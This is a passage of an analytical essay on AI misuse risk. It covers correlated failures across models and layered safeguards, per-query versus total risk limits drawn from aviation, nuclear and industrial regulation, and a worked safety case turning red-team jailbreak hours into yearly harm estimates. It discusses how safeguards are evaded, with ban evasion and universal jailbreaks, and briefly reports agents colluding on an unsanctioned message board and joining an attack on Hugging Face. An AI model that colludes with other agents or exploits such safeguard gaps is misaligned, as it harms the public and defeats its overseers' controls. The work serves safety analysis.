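Real models are closer to the bad-prompt system than to the even-chance one. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark 150 times each on Google's Gemma 3n E4B, and 0.63% of the answers were unsafe. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce an unsafe answer, about 61% of them would have done so at least once. Only 290 (5%) did, and on average about one in eight of their answers was unsafe. Some of this clustering may come from the automated judge, which agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of answers and could have repeated the same mistake across answers to one prompt.

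Failures also cluster among similar prompts. For another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the study took prompts that had passed five initial tests and ranked them by predicted risk, based on their wording and meaning. In the riskiest tenth, 41% later produced an unsafe answer, compared with 16% of all those that had passed. Testers can therefore concentrate on prompts that resemble known failures, although attackers can do the same.

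The most capable models show a similar pattern on harmless tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on simple puzzles, such as counting mugs in a picture, in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. If their mistakes had been spread randomly across attempts, they would have got 16 out of 16 attempts at a group (four per puzzle) right 52% to 72% of the time. They did so 80% to 92% of the time, because their mistakes were concentrated on fewer puzzles.

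Asking the same model again is a weak check on its first answer because models often repeat their errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning increased the matches in all ten comparisons, though it also made the models wrong less often. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors that vary between attempts become much rarer as models grow, while errors that a model repeats every time remain about as common. If harmful answers follow the same pattern, better models will fail less often, but a larger share of their failures will be repeatable.

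Software around a model can also turn one bad answer into many. Some AI agents store the result of a long chain of reasoning and reuse it, even after the facts have changed. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one stored shortcut supplied 2,427 outdated answers under simple methods that count successes and failures, and 29 under a more sensitive test. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a low risk per stored item does not keep the risk low over a whole period, because a system that keeps adding items will eventually accept a bad one. If 1,000 stored answers each have an independent 1% chance of being bad, at least one is almost certainly bad.

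### Mistakes that different models share

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

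When a user checks one chatbot's answer with another, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but was often outvoted.

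Developers face the same problem when they use several models to judge whether outputs are safe. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately

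k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible answers.

Correlations between pairs of models do not fully predict how often a larger group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 language models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. Seventeen is a small count, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is still above the prediction.

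Shared failures also change the risk across an industry. The earlier 65% yearly chance of an attack on critical infrastructure assumed that ten companies, each with a 10% chance of enabling one, failed independently. If they always fail together, that chance falls to 10%, but in any year when one fails, all ten do. The expected number of companies that fail per year is one in both cases.

### Safeguards that miss the same requests

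Developers often combine safeguards so that a harmful request succeeds only if it gets past all of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that this adds no protection if every safeguard fails under the same conditions. Suppose that two safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, a share p₁p₂ gets past both. In general, the share is

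p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is positive, multiplying the two rates understates the risk.

A developer that does not know ρ can still bound the share of requests that get past both safeguards. That share can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because every such request has to get past the better safeguard. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example with error rates of 10% and 5%. The errors coincide 0.5% of the time if they are independent, but could coincide up to 5% of the time if they are not.

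As safeguards improve, multiplying their miss rates can underestimate their joint miss rate by a larger factor. Suppose that two safeguards each miss one harmful request in 1,000, and a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a day. If the misses are independent, one request in a million gets past both safeguards, or one every ten days. If the misses have a correlation of 0.1, about one in 10,000 gets past both, or ten a day. The maximum is 100 a day, which occurs if both safeguards miss the same requests.

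Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures on 560 dangerous actions that AI agents might propose, such as deleting a database. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their failures were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Adding the second judge still halved the number of misses, but an independent judge would have reduced them far more.

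Pairing one of the judges with a simple filter that looks for fixed text patterns worked better. The filter alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their separate miss rates. Yang did not have enough data to establish that their failures were independent. Nobody was adapting the actions to get past the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the filter's patterns could avoid them.

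Using models from different families is less effective than using different kinds of safeguards. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models in a pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. The models' accuracy mattered as much as how different they were.

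Safeguards may fail together because some harmful requests are hard for any of them to stop. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran automated attacks on seven safeguards around an older open model. Among pairs that did not include the strongest safeguard, differences in how readily the unprotected model gave each harmful answer accounted for 71% of the correlation between their failures. In every comparison precise enough to tell, attacks on the complete set also succeeded more often than predicted by combining the results for separate safeguards. A developer therefore needs to test the whole set together.

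Even that test can miss a shared cause of failure outside the safeguards, such as the software flag that disabled both blocking and logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Correlation has the opposite effect when every stage must work for a task to be safe. If the three stages of an agent's work each fail in one task in 1,000 and always fail together, 0.1% of tasks have a failure, while adding up the rates gives an upper limit of 0.3%. Bensalem and colleagues warn that stages built on the same model may share failures, so a guarantee that adds up their failure rates may overstate the risk.

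### Updates and agents in contact

A model update can change the failure rate for every user at once. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95. False alarms on 379 safe actions fell from 76 to 4, so the newer model was more permissive in general. The version was probably not the only influence, since an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6, with somewhat different instructions and larger batches, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms.

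A company that relies on another developer's model may not know when the version changes. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as another judge, Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. Bensalem and colleagues say that developers must estimate failure rates again from new data whenever the underlying model changes. Frequent updates also create more chances to introduce a flaw like the one in the hidden-flaw system. If each of 12 updates a year had an independent 1% chance of introducing such a flaw, the chance of at least one in the year would be about 11%.

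Agents can also influence one another while they work. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some 1,200 OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Tests of agents working alone can't measure this kind of dependence, so testers also need trials that count a whole group of agents as one unit.

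### One patch for every copy

Defenders of per-query limits can reply that a shared flaw is easier to fix than many unrelated ones. One patch protects every copy of the model that the developer runs, whereas a ban stops only one account. If the hidden-flaw system did have the flaw, a developer that fixed it within an hour would limit the damage to about 4,200 failures. Even if the fix took three and a half days, the total would be 350,000, slightly fewer than the 365,000 that the even-chance system produces every year. The even-chance system has no single flaw to repair, so its failures continue until the developer makes the model safer in general.

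This argument depends on how quickly the developer notices the flaw. The filter gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms lasted 11 months. At 100,000 failures a day, a flaw that lasted that long would cause more than 33 million failures.

How much a patch covers also matters. Blocking one bad prompt does not block its rewordings, and the clustering that Broadwater and Broadwater found suggests that some of those will cause failures too. The pattern filter in Yang's study had received new rules for dangerous actions it had missed in one collection. It then missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in that collection, but 52.9% in another collection, which mostly concerned subjects its rules did not target, such as cloud services.

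A patch can also improve one safeguard without improving the whole set. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the filter's misses by a fifth, but they added nothing to a set that included any three of Yang's four AI judges, because those three would already have caught, between them, every action that the new rules stopped. Multiplying failure rates would have wrongly suggested that joint failures also fell by a fifth.

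Finally, a developer can patch only the copies it controls. When a company publishes a model's parameters, people can keep running the old version after a fix comes out, and attackers have good reason to do so.

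## Whether the kind of harm decides the unit

A patch helps only if people can bear the damage done before it is released. They usually can when a chatbot gives a rude answer or a faulty line of code, but not when it helps someone start a pandemic. A limit per query may therefore suit harms that are small, separate and repairable, while irreversible harms need a limit on the total risk across all queries.

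### Low-stakes and high-stakes failures

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano draws this distinction in his post *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if a small number of the system's decisions can't matter much, and only its average behavior over a long period does. That period must be much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the system, so that if the system starts to behave badly, the developer can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

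Christiano also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions the system makes, ρ the most any one decision can change the value of the outcome, and k the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can train it on the results. The total value should fall short of a well-aligned system's by at most an amount proportional to ρk√T.

For example, suppose the worst mistake costs $1, retraining lags 10,000 decisions behind, and the constant of proportionality is 1. The average shortfall is then at most 10 cents per decision over 10 billion decisions, and at most 1 cent over a trillion, because √T grows more slowly than T. But if one mistake could cost $1 billion, the bound over a trillion decisions would be $10 million per decision, which is useless. The standard proof covers only training problems with a simple mathematical form, though Christiano argues informally that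 neural networks should behave similarly.

The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining. A harm can therefore be low-stakes because each failure is small, because the developer reacts quickly, or both. The same failure becomes more serious the longer it goes unnoticed.

Christiano calls the other half of the problem "handling catastrophes" and says he does not quite know how to formulate it. The personal notes *low vs high stakes alignment*, which discuss his post, describe the aim as ensuring that no particular action causes something really bad, and add that this is not necessarily a harder version of the low-stakes problem. A system could avoid every disaster and still routinely give poor answers, so a developer that meets one kind of limit has not shown that it meets the other.

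Small decisions can also add up to a large, irreversible change. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do great damage there if people could not understand what the steps were leading to. A limit on the average harm per decision would not prevent this if testers judged each step harmless.

### A small harm, a catastrophe and a mixed case

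Errors in computer code are a fairly pure example of additive harm. Suppose the example service answers 365 billion queries a year and each answer saves the user an average of 5 cents' worth of time. One answer in 1,000 contains an error that costs the user 50 cents to fix. Over a year the service provides $18.25 billion in benefits and does $182.5 million of harm. If use doubles, both figures double, and the benefits are still 100 times the harm. The service does more good than harm at any error rate below one in ten, however many users it has. A cap on total errors would only prevent people from getting useful answers.

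If one query in 100 trillion led to a pandemic, the same service would have about a 0.4% chance of causing one in a year and a 3.6% chance over ten years. With ten times as many queries and the same failure rate, the chance over ten years would be 31%.

The size of the harm does not decide the unit by itself, however. Someone who simply compared expected benefits with expected harm would set a per-query rate for catastrophes too. If a pandemic did $10 trillion of damage and each answer was worth 5 cents, they would accept any risk below one in 200 trillion per query, no matter how many queries there were. The case for limiting total risk needs another premise. One possibility is that no number of small conveniences can make up for a catastrophe. Another is that the failure rate is only an estimate. A developer that underestimates the rate of coding errors will soon find out and can correct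 it, but the first clear evidence that it underestimated the risk of a pandemic might be the pandemic itself.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, build the first premise into a formula for judging AI deployments. They subtract the expected cost of failures such as mistaken refunds from the value of the service. For each severe failure that has no defensible price, such as a serious clinical error, the developer instead sets a maximum probability, and no amount of extra value can compensate for exceeding it. Yet Abbas and colleagues state these maximums per request, not for the whole deployment.

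Even a yearly limit is a rate. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to 63% over a century. The yearly limit has to fall over time to keep down the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. If the limit started at 1% and halved every year, that chance could never exceed 2%.

Suicide is a mixed case. If bad answers contributed to the death of one user in a million each year, a service with 100 million users would contribute to 100 deaths a year. The deaths are separate, and the developer can learn from each, as with coding errors. But nobody can undo them, and the benefits of the service go mostly to other people. Doubling the users would double both the benefits and the deaths without making the exchange fairer to the people who died. The developer could use a rate per user to measure how much danger each person faces, and the yearly count to decide how much to spend on preventing more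 deaths.

In other mixed cases, the developer can separate the two kinds of harm. Abbas and colleagues discuss a customer-service assistant that may draft an explanation of a refund but needs a separate check before issuing the refund. A rate is then adequate for badly worded messages, and the developer can set a much stricter limit on irreversible actions.

### Aircraft

Airliner systems have one of the best-known numerical safety limits. A failure condition that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to the British authority that certified Concorde.

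In the 1960s, the British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated that 10% of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which left one per 10 million hours for all such causes together. Checking that every hazard combined stayed below this level proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

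one in a million × 1/10 × 1/100 = one in a billion per flight hour.

Aviation sets its limits per flight hour whatever the severity of the failure, but allows less severe failures to happen more often. The most severe class below catastrophic, which may kill a small number of people, has a limit of about one failure per 10 million flight hours. The limit is one per 100,000 for failures that may cause injuries and one per 1,000 for those that cause only discomfort.

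The number of accidents that the one-in-a-billion figure allows grows with the hours flown. If a fleet flew 10 million hours a year, the 100 conditions together could cause one catastrophe a year within the limit, and at 50 million hours they could cause five. The FAA says its values are not goals for the accident rate, and it has left them unchanged since the 1970s because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable.

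Others pressed for a response to growing air traffic. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, counted an average of six fatal commercial aviation accidents a year in 1994–96. In 2000 it estimated that there could be nine a year by 2007 if flying grew as projected and the accident rate stayed the same. Two national commissions had already recommended cutting the rate by 80% over the decade, which on GAO's projection would have meant fewer than two fatal accidents a year. By October 2007, fatal crashes had fallen by 65% in a decade, according to Arkansas Online (2007). Officials had set a target for the accident rate because they were concerned about the total number of accidents.

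### Industrial protection and nuclear reactors

Engineers who design electronic safety systems for factories follow the international standard IEC 61508, which states its limits in two units. For protection that rarely has to act, they limit the average probability of a dangerous failure each time it is needed. For protection in frequent or constant use, they limit the frequency of dangerous failures per hour, according to the testing company Intertek (2026). The dividing line between rare and frequent use is once a year, according to a poster by the equipment maker PR electronics.

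Both limits start from a tolerable accident rate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* describes the calculation, which divides the tolerable number of accidents a year by the number of times a year that the protection has to act. The result is the largest share of those occasions on which the protection may fail. If a valve has to act once in ten years and one accident in 10,000 years is tolerable, the limit is one failure in 1,000 demands. If the valve had to act five times as often, the limit would be one in 5,000. For protection in constant use, engineers use the tolerable accident rate itself as the limit on failures per hour.

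By this rule, a chatbot's filters need a limit per hour or year because they are in constant use. A limit per demand would suit a mechanism for shutting down an AI system that tried to escape its operators' control, if such attempts happened less than once a year.

American nuclear regulators combine limits per reactor with limits on individual risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the goals adopted in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the plant should add at most 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer.

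The NRC intended the cancer limit to support a goal for society as a whole. But its advisory committee observed in 1985 that the limit actually applied to individual risk, since it did not depend on how many people were affected. A plant near a million people could meet it as easily as one near 10,000, although the same accident might kill 100 times as many people at the more populated site. A limit on the average risk per chatbot user has the same weakness.

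NRC also uses a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. An industry group had proposed the same figure in 1981 because it wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island in 1979 to happen no more than once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have. With 250 reactors, for example, one in 10,000 reactor-years means one accident every 40 years. In 1990 NRC declined to tighten the figure to one in 100,000 for new designs, although the industry had adopted that as its design goal.

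### Risk to one person and risk to society

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes most clearly between the two kinds of risk. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the highest tolerable risk of death at one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

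A low individual risk can still add up to a troubling total. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, or nearly 40 people in a population of some 57 million. That was below HSE's one-in-a-million threshold, but HSE still took enforcement action and ran publicity campaigns, partly because some landlords were putting young tenants at risk by skipping cheap safety checks. The 100 suicides in the mixed case above would be exactly at that threshold.

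Societal risk concerns how often an event happens and how many people it affects. HSE describes it with an F-N curve, a graph of the frequency F of events that kill at least N people. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency at one industrial site is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the risk from chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

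HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended this point to larger accidents at chemical sites by assuming that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that kills 500 people would be permitted at most once in 50,000 years, and one that kills 5,000 at most once in 500,000 years. California's AI law has a similar threshold but no permitted frequency.

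These limits apply to each site, not to the country. If 5,000 sites each only just met HSE's limit, Britain could expect one accident a year with at least 50 deaths.

### Where the limits came from

| Field | Unit | Limit | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems | Flight hour, for each catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion | A severe-accident rate of 1 in a million hours |
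| Rarely used industrial protection | Demand | Varies | Tolerable accidents a year, divided by demands a year |
| Constantly used industrial protection | Hour | Varies | Tolerable accident rate |
| American reactors | Reactor-year, for core damage | 1 in 10,000 | In the 1981 proposal, one serious accident in several decades nationwide |
| British industrial sites | Site-year, for 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | A risk that ministers had judged just tolerable |

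Regulators and engineers based each of these limits on an acceptable frequency of accidents, not on what a test could measure, and worked down to a figure for one part or one site. Only the 1981 reactor proposal started from a count for a whole country. The aviation figure came from another rate, and the British figure from the frequency at a single place.

The evidence that regulators tighten limits as exposure grows is weaker. Under IEC 61508, the limit per demand falls automatically when engineers recalculate it with a higher demand rate. HSE expects companies to review their risks periodically, but mainly to take account of new knowledge and techniques. In aviation and nuclear power, the main figures have stayed the same for decades. An AI developer that wanted its failure rate to fall as traffic grew would have better precedents in IEC 61508 and the 1997 aviation target than in the one-in-a-billion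 rule.

Aviation also differs from AI in the size of its worst events. A crash can kill everyone on board, but the death toll is limited, and investigators can learn from the crash before many more crashes happen. For society as a whole, airliner crashes are therefore closer to Christiano's low-stakes case than a pandemic is, which makes a rate per flight hour easier to defend.

### Attackers, updates and missing data

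Attackers are the largest difference because, unlike a worn valve, they can choose the moment when a failure would do most harm. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 trial safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, but said it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. A later NRC paper confirms that the goals do not cover sabotage. The FAA likewise applies its probabilities only to hazards that engineers can control statistically. The older industries thus offer a precedent for numerical limits on an AI agent's accidents, but hardly any for numerical limits on deliberate misuse.

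Updates are a smaller obstacle in principle. After any modification to a certified airliner, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis, though a short statement that the analysis still applies is sometimes enough. An AI developer could adopt the same rule but would find that statement harder to justify because, as Abbas and colleagues point out, an update can silently change behavior that testers had already checked.

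When engineers lack the data to validate an important assumption, the FAA asks them to make the analysis or design more cautious, or to show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. HSE goes further when the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, assuming that the event will happen and concentrating on the consequences. For biological misuse, HSE's approach would mean assuming that some attackers will get past the safeguards and asking what else would stop them.

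The FAA also has a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so applying the rule doesn't require a failure rate. The rule transfers well to AI. A search for single points of failure might have found the software flag behind the filter gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, without anyone estimating how often such a gap would occur.

HSE's way of assessing individual risk could help too. Assessors define several hypothetical people, including the most exposed, and check that each has enough protection, rather than averaging over everybody or studying each real person. Near a nuclear plant, one might be a child who is always in the nearest house. A chatbot developer could define a user with psychosis who chats for four hours a day, and another who is 14 and has a new account. This would avoid relying on an average that hides the risk to a vulnerable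 few. Account-splitting would also matter less, since the amount of use is part of the definition.

### Limiting each person's risk or the sum

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the unit. One may hold that nobody should have to bear a serious risk for the benefit of others, however large the benefit. HSE bases its upper limit on individual risk on this view, which HSE calls an equity-based criterion. The other may hold that a death is equally bad whether the risk was concentrated on a few people or spread over many, so only the number of deaths matters. NRC's advisory committee took the total into account in 1980, when it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity, alongside limits on individual risk. Pollution from generating the same amount with coal would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people.

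An invented example shows how the two views can conflict.

| Activity | People exposed | Each person's risk of death a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| B, with separate deaths | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| C, with one event that kills everyone exposed | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

HSE's limit of one in 10,000 for the public would rule out A and permit B and C. A cap of five expected deaths a year would permit A and rule out B and C. A defender of individual limits can argue that everyone in B faces a trivial risk, which most would accept for a modest benefit. A defender of the cap can reply that ten times as many people die in B as in A, and that their deaths are just as bad even though nobody could have named them in advance.

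Neither rule distinguishes B from C, although B causes about ten deaths every year while C causes none in almost every year and 100 million in a rare one. An F-N curve does. If the line in HSE's withdrawn guidance were extended to 100 million deaths, it would allow such an event a probability of at most one in 10 billion a year, and C's probability is 1,000 times higher. HSE meant its criterion for industrial sites, so this is only an illustration.

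Experts also disagree about whether large accidents deserve extra weight beyond the number of deaths. The NRC's advisory committee proposed a modest extra weight, raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that an accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000. In later guidance, HSE reported that research had questioned such weighting, and it preferred to use the expected number of deaths. The argument for extra weight is strongest when the survivors could not rebuild, because the death toll then leaves out much of the loss.

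HSE combines the two views by applying them in order. It first rules out any individual risk above the ceiling, almost regardless of cost. Below the ceiling, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a developer could not justify a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of death for users with psychosis by citing the benefits to everyone else. It also could not use a tiny average risk to justify skipping a cheap measure that would prevent dozens of deaths.

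## How a safety case can connect the units

Whichever limits a developer adopts, testers can measure only how often its safeguards fail on a set of requests and how many hours skilled people need to get past them. Neither figure measures the risk to the public, so some researchers think that no single unit is enough and that a developer should use both figures in a safety case to derive a claim about the whole deployment.

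Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to help someone cause serious harm. Once a model is capable enough, the developer needs a control case, arguing that the safeguards keep the remaining risk tolerably low.

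### From red-team hours to yearly risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote out a control case for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Its main claim is that the AI assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more expected harm than a threshold the developer chose in advance, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. The case covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

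The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get harmful requests answered. Experts write a set of requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red teamers try to get them answered, in any order and any wording, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Each red teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer combines the curves into a distribution, to account for the fastest red teamers and not only the average one.

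Bans need a separate test, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds hours to their total. Another team estimates how many hours to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal ways of getting accounts. The protection depends on how hard accounts are to replace, as in the earlier calculation with bans.

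The next step converts hours into risk. Let p₀(t) be a novice's chance of success after t days of work with the unprotected model, and p₁(t) the chance with the protected one. If the novice makes Q requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q).

Safeguards delay a novice's progress. Suppose a novice who makes three requests a day to the unprotected model would have a 5% chance of success after 20 days and 60 answers. If evading the safeguards takes 30 more days, the novice reaches the same 5% chance only after 50 days, and many people will have given up by then.

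The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the chance of success averaged over patient and impatient people. The developer calculates this harm for the protected model and again for a world without the model. The difference is the risk that the model adds, which has to stay below the threshold.

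Red teaming supplies only E(r). The developer estimates Q and p₀ with the help of capability tests. Experts estimate the number of attempts, people's patience and the damage. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes, for instance, that attempts are independent and that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They concede that some assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

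To support the main claim, which also depends on points outside the formula, the developer has to argue that no other route to harm matters, that its red teamers are more competent than novices, and that the safeguards in use are at least as strong as the ones it tested. Much of the support for these points again comes from expert assessment.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 people start a project to build a weapon with a chatbot's help. Each of them needs 40 answers that the safeguards are supposed to block. One try in 100 produces a usable answer, and a try takes six minutes on average, including the time to replace banned accounts. One answer therefore takes ten hours and all 40 take 400 hours. The rest of the project takes 200 hours, so the whole project takes 600.

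These people are willing to spend 200 hours on average, and the share willing to spend at least t hours is e^(−t/200). At 600 hours that share is e⁻³, or 5%. The safeguards and the work involved thus deter 95 of the 100. Of those who finish, 2% succeed, so the expected number of successes is

100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1 a year.

The same safeguards therefore fail on 1% of tries, let about one attacker in 1,000 succeed, and allow one success per decade across the deployment.

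Some of those successes would have happened without the model. If the project takes 1,000 hours without AI, 0.7% of the attackers will finish it, and the expected number of successes is 0.013 a year. The model therefore adds about 0.086 a year. If the threshold is 0.1 added successes a year, the developer may release the model. If the model had no safeguards, the project would take 200 hours, and the expected number of successes would be 0.74 a year.

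The next table shows how the 0.1 successes a year would change if one input were ten times lower or higher.

| Input | Value in the example | Successes a year if ten times lower | Successes a year if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Chance that a finished project works | 2% | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Hours spent evading safeguards | 400 | 0.60 | practically 0 |
| Hours of other work | 200 | 0.24 | practically 0 |
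| Hours an average attacker will spend | 200 | practically 0 | 1.5 |

The number of successes depends most on how patient attackers are. A tenfold increase in patience produces 15 times as many successes, and a tenfold decrease leaves almost none. Successes rise only in proportion to the number of attempts and the chance that a finished project works. Patience has a larger effect because it appears in an exponent, together with the length of the project. For a 20-hour project, however, making attackers ten times more patient would add only 9% to the number of successes, and the number of attempts would matter far more.

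Patience is also the hardest input to measure, because nobody can survey a representative sample of would-be attackers. If the average were 400 hours instead of 200, the model would add 0.28 successes a year, almost three times the threshold. A developer should therefore report the result for a range of values, not just its best guess.

The failure rate per try is easier to measure and also has a large effect. If it rose from 1% to 10%, evading the safeguards would take 40 hours instead of 400, and successes would rise sixfold. If it fell to 0.1%, evasion would take 4,000 hours and attackers would do better to work without the model.

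The example treats the model only as a way to save time, as Clymer and colleagues do. On that assumption, someone who never gives up has a 2% chance of success with or without the model, so it adds no risk from that person. But good advice may also prevent mistakes. If the model's help raised the chance from 2% to 4%, five people who never gave up would alone add 0.1 successes a year. Safeguards that only slow people down would not stop them.

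### What should reopen the case

A safety case describes the attackers and safeguards at a particular date, so Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing after release. Red teamers can search for jailbreaks for months, follow what people post online, and buy them on black markets with the resources a novice would have. The developer forecasts the risk a month ahead. If it expects the risk to pass the threshold, it has that month to improve the safeguards or restrict access before the risk gets too high.

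To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. Novices partway through a project then progressed as fast as with an unprotected model. With the example settings, the yearly risk exceeded the threshold after three months. The month is only a placeholder, and they say it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

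The worked example has a thin margin, so fairly small changes would require reassessing it. Each row below changes only one input.

| What the developer watches | Value in the case | Value that breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | More than 116 |
| Hours needed to evade safeguards | 400 | Fewer than 374 |
| Share of attackers with an unfiltered route | 0% | More than 2.2% |
| Days a year with a public universal jailbreak | 0 | More than 8 |

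The developer can count queries but not attempts. A free version or a launch in a new country might bring in more attackers without adding much traffic, so changes in who uses the product deserve a review even when traffic barely changes. Volume also matters, because a larger public includes more people who look for jailbreaks. Many of them mean no harm, but they may share what they find with people who do.

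If a universal jailbreak became public, the 400 hours would fall to almost nothing and successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.74 a year, but the failure rate over all traffic would hardly change.

A developer needs to check separately that its filters cover the whole service, because they can be off on part of it, as they were on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The developer could send harmless test requests through every route to the model each day and confirm that the filters block and record them.

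The eight-day limit assumes that a jailbreak helps only people who start their projects while it works. The limit would be shorter if the jailbreak also helped people whose projects were already under way. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice gains nothing from more than a fixed number of answers a day (three, for example). If someone could instead collect all 40 answers in an afternoon and continue offline, a fix the next morning would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

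### How volume affects detection

More traffic makes a failure more likely, but it also gives the developer more chances to notice a recurring one. Suppose two services each fail on one query in a billion, and monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each failure.

| | Small service | Large service |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a day | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Average time between failures | 100 days | 1 day |
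| Chance of a failure within 30 days | 26% | practically 100% |
| Chance of catching one within 30 days | 3% | 95% |
| Average wait until the first catch | 1,000 days | 10 days |
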